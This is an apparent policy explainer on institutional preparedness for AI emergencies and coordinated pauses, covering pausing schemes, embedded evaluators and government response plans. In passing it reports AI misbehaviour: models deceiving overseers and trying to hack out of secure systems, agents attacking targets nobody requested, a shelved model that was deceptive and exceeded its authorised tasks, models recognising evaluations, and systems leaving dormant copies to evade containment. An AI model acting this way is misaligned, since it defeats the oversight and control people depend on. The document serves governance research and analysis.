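# Institutional Preparedness for a Coordinated AI Pause and Emergency Response

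## What an AI emergency and a coordinated pause are

An AI emergency is an event or discovery involving an AI system that threatens severe harm and requires decisions faster than ordinary rule-making allows. One possible response is a coordinated pause, in which several developers or states together temporarily halt specified AI development or deployment under shared conditions. Their ability to do this at short notice depends on their preparedness, meaning the plans, legal powers, staff, communication channels and practice they have before the emergency begins.

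Several kinds of institution would have to work together. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. They hold the models and will often learn of a problem first. AI security institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the US CAISI, are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. Emergency agencies mostly deal with fires and earthquakes, but some now have an AI role. California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, examine models and company practices but are not part of the developers or the state.

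Preparedness, in the narrow sense, means being ready to respond to an emergency, as distinct from making one less likely, but writers on AI often use the word for both. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) counts efforts to predict, detect or prevent emergencies as preparedness. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares its own subject to fire-resistant building codes, which are a form of prevention, rather than to fire escapes. Preparedness in the narrow sense has had less attention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) finds that the literature on loss of control deals almost entirely with alignment and prevention, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current incident response as fragmented and sometimes improvised. A checklist for countries in *Frontier AI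 Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests what this preparedness would include: an emergency plan that covers AI, arrangements between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios, and reviews after incidents.

Developers may pause before any harm occurs or during a crisis. In both cases, their ability to stop together on short notice depends on preparation.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2024 statement

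On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought the idea of a joint halt to a wide public with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, but no laboratory paused.

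The letter contained no procedure for checking who had stopped and named no law under which a government could order the moratorium. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later rejected the idea for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He is not a neutral judge, since his company would have had to stop, but his objection concerns what people would do with the time, which the letter treated only briefly.

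In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computing. In a statement reprinted in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they asked states to agree on emergency preparedness measures, however quickly AI advanced. An international body would bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that each state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning levels fixed in advance). Experts and authorities would draw up contingency plans and arrangements for reporting incidents.

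So the request was now to build the means to stop, rather than to stop. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, who would have to use those means, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress."

### Four kinds of emergency

Emergencies differ in whether harm has begun and in whether switching a model off would help.

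Sometimes the emergency is only a test result. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a company's evaluators find that a new model is close to deceiving its overseers reliably, and fear that it may soon hack its way out of the company's secure systems. Nobody outside the company has noticed. The company may have days or weeks to restrict who runs the model, repeat the tests and inform the government. The case is hard because everyone has to act on a forecast, and because the company fears that a less cautious competitor will overtake it if it holds back. A coordinated pause suits a dangerous capability of this sort better than any other emergency, since competitors would hold back too.

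Legal definitions fit an AI emergency rather poorly. Under the EU AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a "serious incident" is one that leads to one of several listed harms, such as a death or the irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, lists what counts as a "critical safety incident", and the first three entries all require that harm has already happened. An alarming test result would not meet the EU definition or any of those three entries.

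Misuse by outsiders requires different responders. Wasil and colleagues give two examples. In the first, a foreign actor steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work). In the second, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the second case, the developer can close accounts and repair the safeguards while police and health authorities look for the users. After a theft, the developer cannot shut down the stolen copy, and a domestic pause on training does not affect it.

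In the broad sense, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Gruetzemacher uses a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible." The July 2026 breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, would probably not meet the stricter definition, since according to Amodei no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The broad definition includes such events and seems better for planning, because these are the cases institutions can still learn from.

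Gruetzemacher divides the severe cases by whether the system works to undermine human control. If it does, responders would escalate in steps, from closer monitoring and isolation to cutting networks and, at the extreme, power. If many agents are only interacting faster than people can supervise them, automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges should be enough, because disconnecting the agents ends the problem. The proposal is based on analogies with finance and nuclear plants, and responders may not know at the start which kind of case they have.

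A widely used service can also fail without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. If a model that thousands of organisations relied on failed in the same way, the urgent task would be to restore it, perhaps by returning to an earlier version, and a halt would prolong the damage. A government that switches off a popular model to stop its misuse also causes an outage, so it has to be ready to handle both the misuse and the outage.

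### The parts of a pause

The word "pause" is vague until someone specifies what stops, who stops, what starts the pause, what ends it, and who judges.

A pause may stop training, internal use, release or access. The 2023 letter concerned training alone, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* explained that systems already on the market could stay there. Internal use is easy to overlook. In the loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the danger grows after the developer uses an unreleased model for AI research, so a pause on public release would not address it. A pause on access is narrower and limits which customers can use a model and which abilities are switched on for them.

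A pause has to include everyone who could take advantage of the others' restraint. In 2023 the institute described "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models, but that pool may not stay small. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, though some may not be at the frontier.

The trigger is the finding or event that, by prior agreement or law, starts the pause. The 2023 letter had no trigger and asked for an immediate halt. Some later schemes would tie the pause to failed safety evaluations. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with the social enterprise Concordia AI in 2025. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that, if crossed, can lead to limits on further development or release.

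A restart condition states what someone must show, and to whom, before work resumes. A six-month limit is easy to check, but its expiry doesn't show whether the danger has passed. The Venice scientists proposed a more demanding test as a standing requirement for advanced models. The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system has a low probability of causing harm, and independent experts would have to approve it before training or deployment continued. This would also work as a restart condition, but the difficulty would then lie in choosing the experts.

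That is why the last part is a judge, who decides when work must stop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slower pace. Amodei's answer is to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each company so that they can verify its commitments. This would help establish the facts, but it leaves open who makes the decision to stop once an evaluator has reported something alarming.

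A recall is one of three other measures that are easy to confuse with a pause. It takes back a model already in use, but the developer can go on training the next one. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The Act uses "withdrawal" to mean keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

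In a slowdown, work continues at a lower rate. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A slowdown may be easier to agree to than a halt, but it is probably harder to check, because the parties first need a common measure of speed. The heads of the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on September 12, 2026, but *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

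A permanent ban has no restart condition. The best-known call for a prohibition, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, does include conditions for ending it. It would forbid the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. But it doesn't specify who would declare that these conditions hold, so in practice the prohibition might never end.

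### The response cycle

Zhang and colleagues list the four phases of emergency response in Chinese law as prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Gruetzemacher uses detection, verification, response and recovery. Neither list treats the decision to stop or public communication as a separate phase, though either could fail independently in a coordinated pause. A fuller cycle has five steps, each with its own requirements.

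| Step | Institution | Power | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Developers, outside evaluators, AI security institutes | Access to unreleased models; a duty to report | Between companies and government |
| Deciding | A named official or body with technical advisers | Authority to declare an emergency on incomplete evidence | Between companies and government |
| Acting | Developers and their regulators, in several countries if need be | Authority to order a halt or recall and to check that it holds | Between rival companies; between states |
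| Informing | An emergency agency or other public authority | Authority to publish what companies have reported | Between the public and authorities |
| Resuming | Independent evaluators and whoever ordered the halt | Authority to extend the halt or lift it | All four |

Some jurisdictions already have deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues list 24 hours under California's law when there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours under New York's for safety incidents, and two days under the EU's voluntary code for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines suit an investigation better than a fast-moving loss of control, which, as Gruetzemacher points out, could happen too quickly for humans to make decisions. They also do little for an employee who sees a problem before the company admits it. Wasil and colleagues describe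 a scenario in which worried staff do not know whom in government to contact, and propose a hotline staffed by trained experts. They also want agencies to decide in advance which findings activate a plan and which agency is responsible for what, so that officials do not spend the first hours of a crisis working out jurisdiction.

Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other machines and start again when the restrictions ease. Responders therefore have to remove the threat before they lift the containment, though they will face pressure to restore a valuable service sooner.

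### Whose trust

Trust between rival companies means each believes the others have stopped too. Without that trust, each has a reason to carry on, whatever it thinks of the danger. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Berkowitz reports that after the September endorsements, David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks meant this as a taunt, but it is also a fair test of how far a public endorsement can reassure a competitor.

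Developers need to trust that reporting an embarrassing failure won't ruin them, and officials need to trust that the reports are complete. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which addresses the first concern. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Such an accord can build familiarity between companies and officials, but officials who doubt a company's report would still need some right to check it themselves.

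A pause between states has to hold even when each side suspects the other of using it to catch up. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. Verification, meaning ways for one party to confirm that another is keeping to a limit, can partly make up for the lack of trust. The Venice scientists noted that it had allowed states to make agreements before despite wider tensions. Verification takes time to develop, and analysts at Chatham House, a London policy institute, argue for doing such work in calm periods, when states can signal commitment without having to provide money immediately.

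The public, by contrast, cannot inspect anything. People who lose a service they depend on have to rely largely on authorities and experts to tell them that the danger is real and, later, that it has passed. If those authorities seem to be repeating what the companies told them, Karpf's question about self-regulation arises again when the authorities most need to be believed.

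## Schemes for a coordinated pause among AI developers

In September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute called for an immediate halt, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a scheme with the parts that the institute's letter had lacked. If a safety test finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in one frontier developer's model, that developer and the others pause similar work until precautions are in place. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though this is easier to agree to while "sufficiently" remains undefined.

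### From a failed test to a restart

The scheme has five steps.

1. The developer or an outside organisation tests every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and holds back related research.
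3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, guards it more closely against theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold.

Much of the scheme's difficulty comes from two definitions that Alaga and Schuett leave open. The first is the danger threshold. If it is too low, false alarms will repeatedly stop the industry, and if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass. The second is the definition of "similar", which determines who has to stop in step 3. Models might count as similar because of their architecture, size, training data or computing power. A narrow definition would let most rivals carry on, while a broad one could halt every company over a fault in one company's data.

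They suggest a higher threshold for restarting than for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could adjust a model until it just passed the test it had failed. They also want participants not to release frontier models for anyone to download, because a developer cannot restrict access to a model once others have copies.

### Four versions

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can hold a developer to the pause.

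| Version | Who tests | What holds developers to it | Who allows the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor's access to the models | The auditor |
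| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is closest to what companies already do. Developers publish their test results, outsiders comment, and bad results bring pressure to pause. It requires no contract or law, so it can start at once and adapt quickly. Alaga and Schuett still rank it last, because money, prestige and national interest can outweigh a company's concern for its reputation, and because a developer that tests its own models can choose tests the models will pass.

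In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract to test their models, notify one another and pause. But courts rarely force a company to carry out a contract, so a developer could break the agreement and pay the penalty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could instead make these duties a condition of membership. That might reduce the antitrust risk of rivals agreeing among themselves to limit their work.

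Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor is the most promising version that companies might realistically accept. Every developer hires the same auditor, which applies the same tests and thresholds to all of them. If one model fails, the auditor tells the other companies, so the rivals need not talk to each other. However, companies may refuse to give one organisation so much power over their revenue. If they hired several auditors instead, they would have to agree on a common threshold across different tests, and they might shop around for the most lenient auditor.

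In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want a legal requirement to pause. It allows the strongest enforcement and is the only version in which a democratically accountable body takes part in the decision. But it is the slowest to set up, companies may lobby to weaken it, and a regulator may be reluctant to use it.

### Objections and replies

Alaga and Schuett admit that they have no empirical evidence for the benefits of their scheme, since nobody has tried it. Their replies to objections also rest mostly on what seems plausible, and some are stronger than others.

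A leading developer might raise a false alarm to make its competitors pause, and a lagging one might do so to catch up. One response is that transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers would make this risky, because several teams would have to take part in the deception. This seems reasonable for outright fraud, but it helps less if a company honestly prefers the more alarming reading of an ambiguous result.

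Developers might also train a model to pass the tests without making it safer. Private test questions and long evaluations with human participants would make this harder. Since 2023, researchers have found a related problem that can arise even when the company is honest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. A secret test does not solve this problem if the model can still recognise it as a test.

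A company could also release a different model from the one the auditor checked. OpenAI's documentation showed that outside testers examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one it released. Alaga and Schuett suggest computing a digital fingerprint of the audited model's weights and having the company that supplies the computing power confirm that the released model matches. This would work for a finished model, but developers keep updating models after release, so someone would have to keep checking.

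A pause might not stop progress. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, and a developer that improved its methods during the pause could advance suddenly once it ended. Alaga and Schuett would limit the data and computing power available for safety work and cap any gain in capability. Those limits would be harder to check than a simple halt, because inspectors would have to look at what researchers are doing as well as whether the machines are running.

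To enforce a pause, they propose penalties large enough to make a breach unprofitable, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and contracts under which cloud companies cut off computing power during the pause. The size of the penalty needed depends on what a company could gain by continuing while others pause.

### Two laboratories

A simple model with two laboratories makes this clearer. Its numbers are hypothetical and represent how good each outcome is for one laboratory, counting both profit and safety.

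| | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory pauses | 3 | 0 |
| The laboratory races | 2 in one case, 4 in the other | 1 |

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 2, and that the laboratory thinks its rival will pause with probability p. Pausing then gives it 3p on average, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means when p is at least 50%. This laboratory would rather pause together with its rival than race while the rival pauses, and it races only because it fears being the only one to stop. Good information about what the rival is doing may be enough to get it to pause.

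If racing alone is worth 4 to a laboratory and p is the probability that its rival pauses, the expected value of racing is 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. That is always exactly 1 more than the expected value of pausing, so no level of trust in the rival makes pausing the better choice. The expected penalty for cheating, which is the chance of detection times the loss if caught, must therefore be at least 1. If inspectors would catch one cheat in four, the loss must be at least 4, as much as the reward for racing alone.

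Between these cases, the trust a laboratory needs rises quickly with T, the payoff from racing alone. Pausing is best when p, the chance that the rival pauses, is at least 1/(4 − T), which is 50% when T is 2, 67% when T is 2.5 and 100% when T is 3. Above 3, only a penalty can make pausing the best choice. The penalty must be larger if it lapses once both sides have broken the agreement. If T is 4 and the rival is 50% likely to pause, the chance of detection times the loss must reach 2 rather than 1, because the penalty would apply only half the time.

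The model leaves out a great deal, including how trust becomes harder to establish with more laboratories. If a company has seven rivals and each is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all seven pause is only 48%. The model also omits states, which can fine a company that races, subsidise it or join the race themselves.

The model also assumes that both laboratories know how dangerous the technology is. A company that thinks the danger is small will value a joint pause at less than 3. A company that expects a disaster to harm everyone, whoever causes it, will see little to gain from racing alone. So two companies can see the same test result but have quite different reasons to pause. Shared evidence of danger could partly replace a penalty by reducing what companies expect to gain from cheating.

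### Anthropic's conditions

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all labs slow down together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. This description fits both cases in the model, which differ in how much a lab gains by continuing while the others have stopped.

In *When AI builds itself*, which the Anthropic Institute published on June 4, 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. They think the world should have the option of slowing or pausing this, and they set conditions for a meaningful pause. They call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

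A coordinated pause would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Alaga and Schuett offered possible answers to these three questions in 2023. Favaro and Clark treat them as unsettled and put more weight on verification. They point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that its inputs have many ordinary uses. The inspections and trust behind arms control treaties took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark don't think the world has that much time.

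Anthropic also said that if systems for verification existed, it expected to slow down or pause, provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This promise requires little of the company until someone builds those systems, although Anthropic said it would help build them. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that one laboratory could pause on its own immediately, but argued that this would mostly change who was in the lead.

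### From the July statement to the September endorsements

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of the frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. It also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause."

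The signatories agreed on little beyond the request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of the comments they attached. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. The long list of names is good evidence that people inside the companies wanted the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence of which scheme they would accept.

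The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wanted the companies to go further. In a September 4 document from the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework".

Eight days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz adds that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could carry out alone. Amodei wrote that some forms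 of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. Altman, however, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Amodei described possible agreements between governments in order of increasing difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Under a more difficult agreement, the United States and its adversaries would test models for cyber and biological risks before release, possibly through a global standards body. An even more difficult one would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent, and argued that slowing from extremely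 fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

A full pause, which Amodei rejects, would go further than any of these. The narrow bans are easier because the parties give up little they want. For the same reason, the bans would do little to stop the kind of race that worries Amodei.

In November, two months after the September endorsements, Amodei followed up with a five-part proposal for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The proposal is closer to Alaga and Schuett's legal requirement than to a voluntary arrangement, but it was still only an outline.

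### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise to let evaluators in had progressed furthest by December. Amodei wanted them to check commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that the company had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) counted six METR evaluators and reported that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their conclusions.

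METR's first report since that announcement shows how much evaluators can do under such terms, and where the limits are. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

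Any slowdown would need this sort of measurement, but other companies could not check it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and the problem is a lasting one, because the details that would best convince a rival that Anthropic had slowed down may also help the rival speed up. Rivals would therefore have to trust METR without seeing those details.

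OpenAI acted later and did less, signing agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but that the arrangement does not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. The terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, support this reading. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or control, but with "scoped rules of access". Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports should at least learn what it could not examine.

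METR is also among OpenAI's four assessors. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it was the only organisation that Alaga and Schuett thought could serve as a mutual auditor. By late 2026 it was working with two of the leading competitors, so part of the mutual-auditor arrangement now exists. A mutual auditor would also need permission to warn one company about a failure at another, and authority over when work resumes. The role Amodei described for embedded evaluators includes neither. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

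### Two decisions at OpenAI

For now, companies make those decisions themselves. OpenAI has held back its own work several times. Altman said the July breach forced the company to pause model training, Axios reports. In August, it slowed development of a new model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns.

In a later case, in September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

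This looks like part of the second step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a developer tests a model, doesn't like the result and holds the model back. It is evidence that a company can give up a planned release for safety reasons while its competitors keep going. But OpenAI itself set the standard, judged the result and decided that the next model was good enough. The decision also concerned a release, and it did not oblige other developers to check their own similar models, the step that would turn one company's caution into a coordinated pause.

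Outsiders can judge such decisions only if employees and evaluators can speak to each other. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how this was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

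It is unclear from the public record who is right. A company has to protect secrets even from people with good intentions, and it may be unable to explain a breach without repeating the information. Yet Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version depends on whistleblowers, and embedded evaluators depend on staff who will tell them where to look. If employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company and its employees. These rules would have to be in place before an emergency, because there would be no time to argue about them during one.

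### China, self-interest and concentrated power

The most common objection to a pause is that China would use it to catch up. Alaga and Schuett thought this fear was overblown in 2023, for three reasons: the pause would be too short to matter, US export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction.

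The last reason is weaker now. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that Chinese models that anyone can download were closing the gap. The argument about the pause's length was never very strong, because under their scheme the pause ends when a model is safe enough, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. The argument about chip controls still has some force. But a pause among American companies alone now looks riskier for them than it did in 2023, which is why so many later proposals depend on talks between the American and Chinese governments.

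Chinese observers also have doubts. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June essay. Anthropic's government work may add to these doubts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a report that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A Chinese laboratory would therefore have reason to want an organisation other than Anthropic to check the pause.

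American critics also question the company's motives. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and accepts that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and he does not want its chief executive to set the pace for everyone. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) doubts the danger itself. It points out that three years after the 2023 letter, humans are still around and US unemployment is only 4.3%. The unemployment figure is a fair reply to people who predicted mass job losses by now, but it has little bearing on whether a more capable system could escape control.

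Self-interest matters for the details of a pause proposal because a company in the lead will tend to prefer rules that freeze the current ranking. It does not show that the proposal is wrong, and a real pause would cost Anthropic revenue too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of making the case to "stop open source" and to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an earlier statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

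Palihapitiya's charge fits Alaga and Schuett's scheme better than it fits that statement, because they ask participants not to release frontier models openly. Their reason is safety, but this would still leave the most capable systems with a few companies, which could restrict everyone else's access during a pause. Alaga and Schuett see a related problem in private pausing agreements, where companies would monitor one another with little or no assurance for the public. They argue that democratic institutions have to be involved if models seriously threaten public safety.

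## Plans for government response to an AI emergency

Even under a legal duty to pause, which Alaga and Schuett prefer in the long run, officials would still have to hear about the danger, understand it, and find someone with the authority to act, possibly within hours. Since 2024, researchers have published several plans for this, some for the US government and others for governments and developers more generally. Some plans name a lead agency and list first steps, while others mainly list unresolved problems.

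### What the plans would put in place

Wasil and colleagues divide the government's job into detection, escalation and response. Escalation is easy to overlook. A junior official might receive an alarming report about a model and not know where to send it, or a senior official might receive it and not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. The paper's main remedy is an AI emergency preparedness office, similar to the White House office for pandemic preparedness. Its staff would keep in regular contact with frontier developers, forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans and alert the president in an emergency. The plans could include flowcharts and contact details for people at AI companies, computing providers and security agencies.

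*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, points to a more basic gap, the lack of a clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It calls for governments and developers to agree on a definition of these incidents and criteria for detecting them. Developers would write escalation protocols, train staff to use them and prepare containment measures. The paper also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

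*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research known as the loss of control playbook, comes closer to setting a threshold. It places 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales: how badly people suffer and how hard the harm is to stop. The mildest events are "deviations". An event is "bounded" loss of control if it passes the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. One advantage of the economic threshold is that officials already use it for other hazards. But most of the report's practical advice is about prevention, such as limiting where AI systems work and what they have permission to do. The report calls for emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, but doesn't set one out.

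The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) for an administration wary of regulation. The report recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. A working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate the agencies, and officials would prepare contingency plans for particular scenarios. The science office would also prepare a plan to make companies share information and test for dangerous capabilities if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

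*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) focuses more on what the parties know about each other. It cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed much less when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even if they preferred to cooperate, partly because they expected less of the others. The paper proposes a registry kept by a public authority. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Good plans could earn a company access to public computing power or government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. The parties would need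 to agree on what they would do if a disaster began, but not on how likely one is.

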